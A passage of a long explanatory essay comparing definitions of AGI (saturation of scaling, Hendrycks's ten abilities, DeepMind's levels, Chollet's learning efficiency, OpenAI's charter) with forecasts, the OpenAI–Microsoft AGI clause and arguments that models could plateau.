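Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, raised the difficulty about scaling in November 2025. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that developers had first scaled pretraining and then switched to scaling reinforcement learning. If someone found another way to train models, he said, people could ask, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

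Sutskever had been discussing value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well an attempt is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing until it receives a score, which may take many thousands of steps. With a value function, it could find out after a thousand steps that an approach was unpromising, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. Sutskever thought developers could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. A better method can therefore have the same effect as more computing power, and a model might have nothing left to gain from scaling with one method but still gain a lot with another.

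If every productive use of computers counts as scaling, the prediction amounts to little more than the claim that some computer program could be an AGI. Sutskever accepts that claim but doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Amodei tried to specify in advance what scaling consists of in his 2017 list of ingredients, but the list includes any training objective that can keep scaling, so it excludes very little.

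The shortened definition fails because it is circular. The full definition avoids this problem only if its supporters specify the training methods and tasks in advance.

### Every cognitive task

It is hard to specify which tasks an AGI must be able to do. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Helen Toner quotes in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), thinks phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" lose people's attention, and that different people interpret them in "massively different ways". When Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023, they did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must do to count as general. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research".

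Any list would also go out of date. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan pointed out in the same article that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which nobody could have expected of people a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think the children are more intelligent than adults were then, because humanity has since accumulated knowledge and changed what it teaches. A machine that did every mental task of 1700 would fail at much of today's schoolwork, and one that does every task of 2026 may likewise fail at the ordinary tasks of a later period.

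Adding learning to the list, as Ngo's framework does, answers Lupyan's point reasonably well, but the definition then depends mostly on learning. Some researchers go further and define AGI by how efficiently a system learns, which competes with the saturation definition.

Even with a fixed list, the word "all" can let a trivial failure disqualify a system. In the comments on *AGI is Here*, one reader argued that a system is narrow AI, however useful, if it can't do something a typical person can do on a computer. Another replied that a few unimportant failures would always remain and that people would be tempted to call the system an AGI for most purposes. The saturation definition allows no such exceptions. If a model did everything except one obscure kind of puzzle, and larger models were slowly getting better at the puzzle, the model would not yet count as AGI. Changing "all" to "virtually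 all" would fix this but bring back Cotra's complaint.

The reader who wanted no exceptions also suggested testing for AGI by whether a system beats 50% of human participants at every task people can define. Almost nobody could pass this test. If skill at one task were unrelated to skill at another, half of all people would pass one task, a quarter would pass two, and about one in a billion would pass thirty, which is seven or eight people worldwide. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the true number would be higher, but almost certainly nobody would pass several thousand tasks.

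Sutskever made this point more bluntly when he told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely instead on continual learning. He would rather picture a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thinks the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", not because it describes an essential end state of intelligence. Pretraining then strengthened the idea, because more pretraining made a model better at nearly everything.

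This complaint about the standard has a good answer, which is that the bar doesn't have to be what one person can do. Davidson's definition appears not to set it there. People do all the tasks between them, so the bar can be what they do collectively. But a saturated model would then be far more capable than any one person, so nobody should describe it as merely human-level.

The objection based on the contrast between a finished mind and a learner is harder to answer. Sutskever's student would keep improving for as long as it worked, and the experience it learned from would be additional data. If scaling is defined broadly enough to include data, such a system would always have something to gain from it. The saturation definition would then exclude a superb learner because it was still learning. To avoid this, a defender would have to distinguish what a system learns by doing its job from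 what it gains when developers train it further, and continual learning makes that distinction less clear.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects similar limits in machines. If she is right, a model that was as good as possible at one ability would have to be worse at another, so no single model could be the best at everything.

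But a child has one brain, which can be in only one state at a time. A company can run several copies of a model with different instructions, letting one explore freely while another checks a plan, and it can build a larger model with room for both abilities. A model also doesn't need to be the best possible at everything to do everything well. Gopnik's example therefore doesn't show that a broadly competent machine is impossible.

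Conflicts between abilities are a bigger problem for the idea that improvement comes to an end, because developers can always adjust a model to do better at some tasks and worse at others. Speed and reliability often conflict, for example, since a model that checks its work makes fewer mistakes but takes longer. At most, saturation could mean that nothing improves without something else getting worse. Even then, a larger model might ease the conflict and improve both.

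### Quickly, reliably and cheaply

"Quickly", "reliably" and "cheaply" each need a threshold set by comparison with something else. A model might translate a contract faster than a lawyer but more slowly than an older translation program. An error rate of one in a thousand is excellent for suggesting restaurants but far too high for calculating doses of medicine. A model might be cheaper than an accountant in Zurich but more expensive than one in Nairobi.

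These properties also do not belong to the model alone. If electricity became cheaper or a cloud company cut its prices, a model that had failed the cost requirement could pass it without any change to its parameters. A shortage of chips could make it fail again. Software matters too. *AGI is Here* argues that Claude and ChatGPT can't make a peanut butter sandwich because of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The post predicts that the same models could do it after a few weeks and some advances in robotics, "though perhaps at the cost of millions of tokens". Readers could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the model can make a sandwich.

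*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the definition can't be simplified by dropping the three words and asking only what a model can do with unlimited time and money. The paper covers tasks where a program can check any proposed answer, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes a set of tests. A machine that knows no mathematics can prove any provable theorem by listing possible proofs and checking each one until it finds one that works.

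The computer scientists Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff found a general way to organise such a search. The machine runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they produce. It gives each program a share of its time that halves with every extra bit in the program's length. A program of $\ell$ bits therefore takes about $2^{\ell}$ times as long as it would on its own, which leads to this bound:

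$$T_U \le 2^{\ell}\, T_A$$

- $T_A$ is the time that the best specialised method needs for the task.
- $\ell$ is the length of that method in bits, when someone writes it as a program.
- $T_U$ is the time that the general search needs.

Suppose the best method takes one second and its program is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters. The search would eventually succeed, but it could take $2^{100}$ seconds, trillions of times the age of the universe.

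Learning shortens the search. If a routine recurs in successful programs, the machine can give it a short name, which shortens every program that uses it. Each bit saved halves the search time. If training reduced the 100 bits to 10, the search would take at most 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Useful hints have the same effect, so ten well-chosen bits in a prompt can make a search about a thousand times faster. Achille and Soatto conclude that, for tasks with a checker, learning only makes success faster, since success was already possible without it.

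The saturation definition has to keep its speed and cost requirements. Without them, the untrained search program would count as saturated on every solvable task that has a checker, even though it has learned nothing. It solves all of these tasks and submits only answers that have passed the checker, so more computing power cannot raise its success rate.

The argument covers only tasks with a checker. Nothing can check a novel or a plan for a Mars mission in this way, so a brute-force search for one would have no stopping point. Achille and Soatto say that their setting is narrow. But "every cognitive task" includes tasks that do have checkers, so the definition still needs the requirements for those tasks.

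Their reasoning also counts against treating scale as a measure of intelligence. If brute force would solve a task in time $L$, a model that has time $T$ must have learned at least $\log_2(L/T)$ bits of useful information to finish in time. For a task that takes brute force a million seconds, a model with a thousand seconds needs about 10 bits, and a model with the full million needs none.

Developers usually increase a model's size and its time for each task together. Achille and Soatto therefore expect a model to learn more at first, because a small model has little room to store shortcuts, and then to learn less once it has enough time to solve everything with fewer shortcuts. They call the end point the "savant" regime, in which a model does everything by exhaustive search. The success rate stays perfect while learning declines, so a graph of accuracy against size would look like saturation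 and would not show the decline. Achille and Soatto would instead measure success per unit of time or computing power.

This is a theoretical limit, and Achille and Soatto present no experiment in which a real language model reached it. The computation brute force requires doubles with every bit, so developers have strong reasons to avoid it. Achille and Soatto note that many companies already reward reasoning models during training for finding short solutions. Their result does show that nobody can infer insight from accuracy alone.

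A defender of the saturation definition can remove some of the vagueness by naming the harness and setting the thresholds in arithmetic operations instead of dollars, so that prices no longer matter. The defender still has to decide where to put the thresholds. Achille and Soatto argue that the best balance between time and accuracy depends on the task and on what the user needs, so developers cannot settle it during training. A doctor with an emergency patient needs an answer in seconds, while a mathematician might be happy to wait a month for a proof.

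The most workable threshold requires the model to be at least as fast, reliable and cheap as the best person available for the job. This fits badly with the requirement that scaling has nothing left to add, because a business that pays for millions of answers would still benefit if the next model halved the price. Developers can often get cheaper answers by training a small model for longer, which is itself a form of scaling, so including cost in the definition makes the point where scaling stops helping even more distant.

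### Walking into a cloud

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, though people often talk about it as if it will arrive on a particular day. Hikers can see the cloud from far below, but after hours of climbing they notice only a faint haze, which gradually thickens around them. Later it thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the clouds, but nobody can say when they went in. For Ord, the clear air above the cloud is superintelligence.

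Ord still sees a use for the term AGI, despite its vagueness. In his analogy, hikers climbing into a cloud can plan to bring ropes for the part where they can't see and cameras for the view from the top without knowing exactly where the cloud begins. A vague idea becomes less useful as people get close to what it describes. Ord thought it was already "a bit misty" in March 2026, after an article in *Nature* had argued that existing systems should count as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher, but he agreed that the matter was debatable.

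Toner also uses the image of a cloud, and she attributes the width of this one to AI's jagged abilities. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier, so it meets some definitions of AGI years before others. If it had advanced evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, it would have met most definitions at about the same time. Toner links to claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, when other serious people thought it was a decade or more away.

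It can be hard to tell whether or when AGI has arrived while AI is still advancing. A blogger wrote in *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (2025) that something was clearly missing from AI, but that it was getting harder to say what. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Simon Willison (2026) quotes, was sure that AGI had arrived, but also that "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know".

The saturation definition might seem to solve this problem, because the end of improvement sounds measurable, while "human-level" is a matter of judgement. Supporters could grant that the start of human-level ability is blurred and place AGI at the later point where no tasks remain.

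The far side is blurred as well, because tasks do not all level off together. Achille and Soatto derive a formula for how much faster a model becomes as its training data grows. They assume that the data comes from the same source as the tasks, and that useful facts keep turning up in it however much of it there is, as seems to be true of human writing. For a solution $T$ tokens long and a training set of $n$ tokens,

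$$\log(\text{speed-up}) \approx T^{\beta} - \frac{\beta\, T}{n^{1-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is about 0.8 for natural language. The second term is what the model has still to gain, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. With ten billion training tokens, a task whose solution takes 10,000 tokens is within about 5% of its maximum on this logarithmic scale, while one that takes a million tokens is still about 13% short. To bring the longer task equally close, developers would need a hundred times as much data. Real training is messier than this, but it gives a reason to expect short tasks to level off first and longer ones to follow gradually, with no moment at which everything stops.

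Ord's defence of vague concepts applies to the saturation definition, which can describe progress towards models with less left to gain from scaling even if no one can name the day they reach that point. The definition is much less suitable when someone needs a date, as in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. People could confirm saturation only after further scaling had repeatedly failed to help. By then, models would probably have been doing most human mental work for years, and anyone who had waited for confirmation before preparing would have prepared too late.

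## Other definitions of AGI and what depends on them

Most other definitions of AGI require only a certain level of ability. A system that reaches that level counts as AGI even if a larger model would do far better, so none of the main alternatives requires that scaling have nothing left to add. The definitions differ on what a system can lack and still qualify. That difference affects forecasts and, until recently, also affected one very large contract.

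### The ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed alternative. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and it scores AI systems against this standard from 0% to 100%. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, although the two disagree about much else.

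The score uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts narrow human mental skills into broad abilities. The theory draws on over a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different mental tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, adapted the human tests for machines and gave each ability 10 points out of 100.

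| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
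| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

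Both models scored zero for memory storage, which tests, for example, whether a system can summarise the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday, or format a balance sheet by a rule someone explained earlier in the week. Neither model's parameters changed during use, so neither learned anything lasting from its users. Developers can work around this by putting long records into a model's context. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one is expensive and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Amodei, by contrast, thought a long enough context might make continual learning unnecessary.

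A system could score 100% without a surgeon's or a patent lawyer's specialist knowledge, because the standard is one highly proficient person, not everybody's skills combined. The standard also excludes physical skill and sets no limit on cost. Speed is one of the ten abilities, but the closest thing to a reliability test is the part of memory retrieval that penalises made-up facts. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people and so makes human labour obsolete. Replacement AI is much closer to the saturation definition, although it includes physical work and doesn't require that larger models be no better.

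### How far from 100%?

Critics have focused on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage with one that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Each system gets 9 points from its two scores. A very slow system could still be intelligent, but Reynolds thinks one that retains nothing between sessions lacks something essential.

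Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the scores for the ten abilities, and the lower $p$ is, the more low scores pull down the result. At $p = 1$ the result is the ordinary average, so scores of 100% and 25% give 62.5%. For the same two scores, the result falls to 50% as $p$ approaches 0, and to 40% at $p = -1$. Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to $1$. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (the total Fourati uses) to 24%.

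GPT-5's lower figure, 24%, depends heavily on the value Fourati substitutes for zero scores. A single zero would make the result zero whenever $p$ is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. With a hundredth instead, GPT-5 would get about 36%. Nobody can tell a model with a millionth of human memory storage from one with a hundredth, so 24% is no more exact than the plain average of 57%. Fourati is right, though, that the plain average hides the worst weakness, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores for that reason. They warn that a model that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

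The weights don't affect what counts as an AGI, because 100% requires full marks for every ability. They matter only for partial scores, such as a claim that a model is halfway there. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with taking its list of abilities from a theory that AI researchers can't revise to suit themselves. But people still have to decide how to adapt the human tests and what memory aids to allow, and these choices matter even at 100%. If graders let a model consult its own notes from earlier sessions, it might score well above zero for memory storage without having learned anything in the sense Hendrycks and colleagues intended.

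It is also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, because the two are correlated in people. That correlation may not hold for a language model, which can repeat any list that fits in its context.

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any claim about how current systems would do is an extrapolation. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attempted one soon after GPT-5's release. Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors. The paper sorted the missing abilities by the kind of advance each would need and concluded that ordinary research and engineering would probably supply nearly all of them. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for instance, GPT-4o had scored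 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%.

The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. On this view, scaling up existing methods would not be enough to reach even the level of one well-educated adult. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The 95% threshold makes the forecast easier to meet, because a model could reach it with half marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else.

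### Levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels to avoid defining AGI by a single threshold. They rate a system separately on how general it is and on how well it performs compared with people who have the relevant skill. The group included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier.

| Level | Performance |
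|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso, because it played chess better than almost everyone and did nothing else. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "emerging AGI", because it could attempt a wide range of tasks but did most of them no better than an unskilled person. They thought "competent AGI" came closest to what people had usually meant by AGI.

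"Levels of AGI" defines a competent AGI as a system that at least matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The system could perform very poorly at the remaining tasks, and the paper's scale doesn't limit how much it costs to run. Even a superhuman AGI could have room to improve, as chess programs did after they surpassed the best human players. The scale's top level is defined by comparison with people, and nothing in the scale corresponds to saturation.

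The scale handles performance better than generality. A program that plays every board game is more general than Deep Blue and much less general than ChatGPT, but the scale has no category between narrow and general for it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two categories with grades that run from a system with one specialised task to one that covers the full range of human tasks. The paper treats generality as one of four properties of an AI agent, along with its autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its surroundings.

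Grades suit models with uneven abilities, since someone can rate a model as broad in text and narrow elsewhere without deciding whether it is "general". But the scale doesn't show when AGI has arrived unless people agree on which grade counts as AGI, and they would still need a list of tasks to test whether a model has reached it.

### How efficiently a system learns

The definitions so far all ask what a system can do. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet's full formula is long, but its core is a ratio that he averages over many tasks:

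$$\text{efficiency} \approx \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before it started learning.
- Experience is the relevant practice or data it received along the way.

According to Bennett's (2025) summary of Chollet's position in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, an AGI acquires new skills at least as well as a person does. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. A test of skill would score them the same, but by Chollet's measure the program that needed 50 games is far more intelligent.

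A system can satisfy Chollet's definition without satisfying the saturation definition, and vice versa. A new system that could learn any job as fast as a clever apprentice, but knew almost nothing yet, would be an AGI by Chollet's definition even though it could do hardly any of the tasks on the saturation definition's list. A model trained on millions of examples of every existing job might do all of those jobs well. It would satisfy the saturation definition but not Chollet's if the list contained no tasks that required learning something new.

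Chollet's ratio also includes training data in its denominator, so a model that becomes more skilled by training on more data may be no more efficient, or even less. This holds even if training is compared with human evolution, as Amodei does, because the denominator includes built-in knowledge as well as experience. Larger models can still score better if they need fewer examples of a new task after training. GPT-3's ability to unscramble anagrams after seeing a few in its prompt was a small example of this.

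How much efficiency matters depends on what the definition is for. A company that wants documents translated has no reason to care how many documents the model read in training. Efficiency matters more for work with few examples to learn from, such as a new field of science or a job that nobody did last year. A long list of existing skills is least useful for predicting what a system will do next in these cases.

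Bennett objects that Chollet's measure treats intelligence as a property of software alone, when a program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the people who judge the result. He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which include both the examples and the energy a system uses. For Bennett, an AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and run useful experiments. It could lack any particular skill it hadn't yet needed.

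Because Bennett includes energy, he shares the saturation definition's concern with cost, but he expects scaling to be a poor route to AGI. He grants that it will work eventually, but says "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He argues that models cope badly with novelty because there are, by definition, few examples of it to train on. His forecast that models like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty is about a method, and people can accept his definition without accepting the forecast.

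### Whether to drop the term

Toner would rather stop using the term AGI, which she thinks lost its usefulness when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT was below human level at most things but clearly general compared with a spam filter. People kept the old term and added a new one, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", for systems like it.

She finds that people use "AGI" mainly for two purposes. They use it to predict that the world will change once some threshold is crossed, and they use it to say that AI is still far from its ceiling. For a threshold, she recommends naming the event that would cause the change:

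- AI that does all the research needed to improve AI, which could lead to very rapid progress
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses on a huge scale
- AI that can maintain its own supply of energy and chips, and so no longer needs people
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

For a distant ceiling, she suggests "superintelligence" or "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The saturation definition doesn't fit this second use because it puts AGI at the ceiling. Someone who held it and said AGI was two years away would be predicting the end of progress, but many listeners would think they were predicting the start of something.

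The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability brings sudden economic effects, because companies and public bodies take years or decades to build products around a new technology and change how they work. If so, a business or government would have nothing in particular to do when AGI was announced, however well the term was defined. The argument is strongest for effects that depend on many organisations adopting AI. It is weaker for automated AI research, the first event on Toner's list, because that could happen inside a single company that already uses its own models.

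Recent events support Toner's complaint about confusion. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, test or threshold. The society, which runs conferences on AGI research, responded by comparing the model's published results with a long list of proposed tests, and noted that researchers have not agreed on a single test. One test on the list is from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and proposed treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

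One reason to keep the term is that, as Bennett points out, AGI is an established area of research. Researchers can work in a field with a loosely defined name, as biologists do without an agreed definition of life. Even Toner accepts that vague concepts are often useful.

Khoja and Hiscott argue, more practically, that a precise definition of AGI would make forecasts easier to compare. When they wrote, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was about ten years away, while Jack Clark of Anthropic expected AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. Nobody can tell how far the two disagree until they are forecasting the same thing. Banning the word would not help, and some of Toner's replacements would also need definitions, since "as adaptable as humans" is hardly clearer than "AGI". The most defensible compromise is to keep the word for the field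 and to state a test whenever a claim, a forecast or a contract depends on it.

### Forecasts for different wordings

Forecasters give very different dates for AGI, partly because they are answering different questions. These are the dates by which they give even odds:

| What has to happen | Who answered | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A "weakly general" system passes four tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 |
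| A model scores above 95% on the ten abilities | Khoja, October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| A "general AI system" passes harder tests, one of them with a robot | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts, published September 2026 | 2042 |
| The same wording | AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2047 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
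| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2116 |

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has an easier and a harder question about when AGI will arrive. The easier one requires a "weakly general" system that can hold a convincing conversation, understand ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all four and be unable to do most jobs. The harder one requires the system to direct a robot that assembles a model car, among other things, so a system that could do any desk job would still fail if the robotics were too poor.

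The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much higher standard. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so falling short in one occupation is enough to delay AGI. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Quoting 2050 without that condition overstates the panel's confidence, because someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%) and would reach even odds only some years later.

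Different people answered these questions, so the wording can't account for all of the 22 years between the easier Metaculus question and the panel. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in the 2023 AI Impacts survey is better evidence of the effect of wording, because both dates come from the same survey. That effect was far larger than the effect of three years of progress, since the forecast date for AI doing every task moved only five years between the 2023 survey and the one published in 2026, even though models improved greatly in that time.

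None of these questions is about when further scaling will stop helping. The saturation definition requires that as well as a demanding level of ability, so a consistent forecaster can't date saturation earlier than that level of ability alone, and will usually date it later. Even Khoja's date for a near-perfect score, one of the earliest in the table, gives almost no information about when improvement would end.

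### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Because the requirement is only "most," a system could meet this definition and still fail at nearly half of that work. The definition doesn't mention cost, and it leaves out everything people do without pay, such as bringing up their own children. Read literally, it includes physical work, which would exclude any system without very good robots.

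The value of work also changes as machines take it over. When Turing described machines that could replace human computers, calculating by hand was a paid job. Once machines could do it for almost nothing, it had little economic value, and the valuable work was whatever machines still did badly. If that pattern continued, a system could take over jobs for decades without clearly doing more than half of the valuable work. A fixed list of jobs from a chosen year would avoid this problem, but the charter doesn't give one.

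For several years, a great deal of money depended on the term "AGI" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. The "AGI clause" that put Microsoft's access to the technology at risk used the definition in OpenAI's charter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Press reports described a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which would have been easier to check but doesn't measure capability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Conversely, if several companies sold equally capable AGIs, competition might keep each company's profits low.

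The two companies weakened the clause before they abandoned it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The agreement at that stage still called for an independent panel to decide whether AGI had arrived, so OpenAI could not decide this alone.

OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause and the panel in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, regardless of how far the technology advances. The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through other cloud companies. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The Irish Times puts that share at 20% and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position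 who said "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The deal now relies on fixed dates and a percentage instead of a definition of AGI, so neither company has to prove that a machine is generally intelligent.

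## The case that models could plateau short of general competence

Scaling improves a model only at what its training data and rewards cover, and only while somebody pays for it. A model could therefore stop improving because developers had used up the data, because the rewards missed an important ability, or because the next improvement cost more than it was worth. Its performance would level off while it still failed at work that people do every day. A plateau is no evidence of AGI unless somebody has separately checked what the model can do.

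This point about evidence holds as long as a plateau short of general competence is possible. Critics who reject the prediction that scaling leads to AGI need reasons to expect such a plateau, and they have proposed several.

### What critics mean by a plateau

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who expects large language models (LLMs) to level off before they can radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", because chess engines show no sign of levelling off. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, yet none of them will ever take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that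 matter more. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess engine would level off at 50% however good it became at chess.

The correction makes Byrnes's view more plausible but harder to test. Rising mathematics scores don't count against it, and only success at one of the missing abilities would. Byrnes has theoretical reasons for expecting these gaps, but he left most of them out of the post because, if they were right, they could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. He did tell a commenter that he thought reinforcement learning had to be much more central, as it is in the brain. At the time, it was only a finishing step in training language models. Developers have since made it a major part of training, so defending that argument now requires a more specific account of what is missing.

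### Abilities that text leaves out

Some abilities barely show up in text, so even a model at the irreducible loss could lack them. A transcript of a therapy session records the patient's words but not their tone of voice. A model could become very good at predicting such transcripts without learning to hear fear in a patient's voice. Adding parameters would not help if nothing in training rewarded the missing skill.

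Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general version of this argument in 2024. Scaling laws describe prediction error, but users care about new abilities, and no comparable law predicts when those will appear or whether they will keep appearing. If models can't do much beyond the kinds of task in their training data, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new kinds of task. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards this sceptical view but called the evidence incomplete.

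Branwen's argument about the last bits of prediction error is one reply. Even tone of voice leaves traces in a transcript, because it affects what the therapist says next, and a model would have to pick up on these traces to eliminate its last errors. Nobody knows how much a model can recover from them. Developers can also change the objective, by training on sound or by rewarding success at a task, so models could keep improving in other ways even if their text prediction stops improving.

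### Running out of text and of answers to check

Training data could run out well before a model reached general competence. Sutskever told Patel that the supply for pretraining is "very clearly finite". Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that transcripts of all of YouTube's roughly 150 billion minutes of video would come to much less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train its Llama 3 models, because most of the video has little usable speech. Removing duplicates and poor material would probably cut the total at least another tenfold. They thought there would always be more data to collect, but that each addition would cost more than the last.

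Many skills have hardly any written record. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, gives psychotherapy as an example. Privacy rules out most recordings, so even professors of clinical psychology have trouble showing their students real sessions. Business deals made behind closed doors also leave few records, and there may be no videos of some obscure factory equipment.

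Developers can sometimes create the training data themselves. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, improved by playing against itself, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games. These programs did a lot of calculation to choose each move, and the developers trained a network to choose similar moves quickly. With a better network, the same amount of calculation produced better games, and the cycle repeated. Self-play worked because a program can use the rules of Go to determine who has won. A program can also test code by running it or check a formal proof, but it can't determine in the same way whether a therapy session succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor expected subjects that suit self-play to be the exception.

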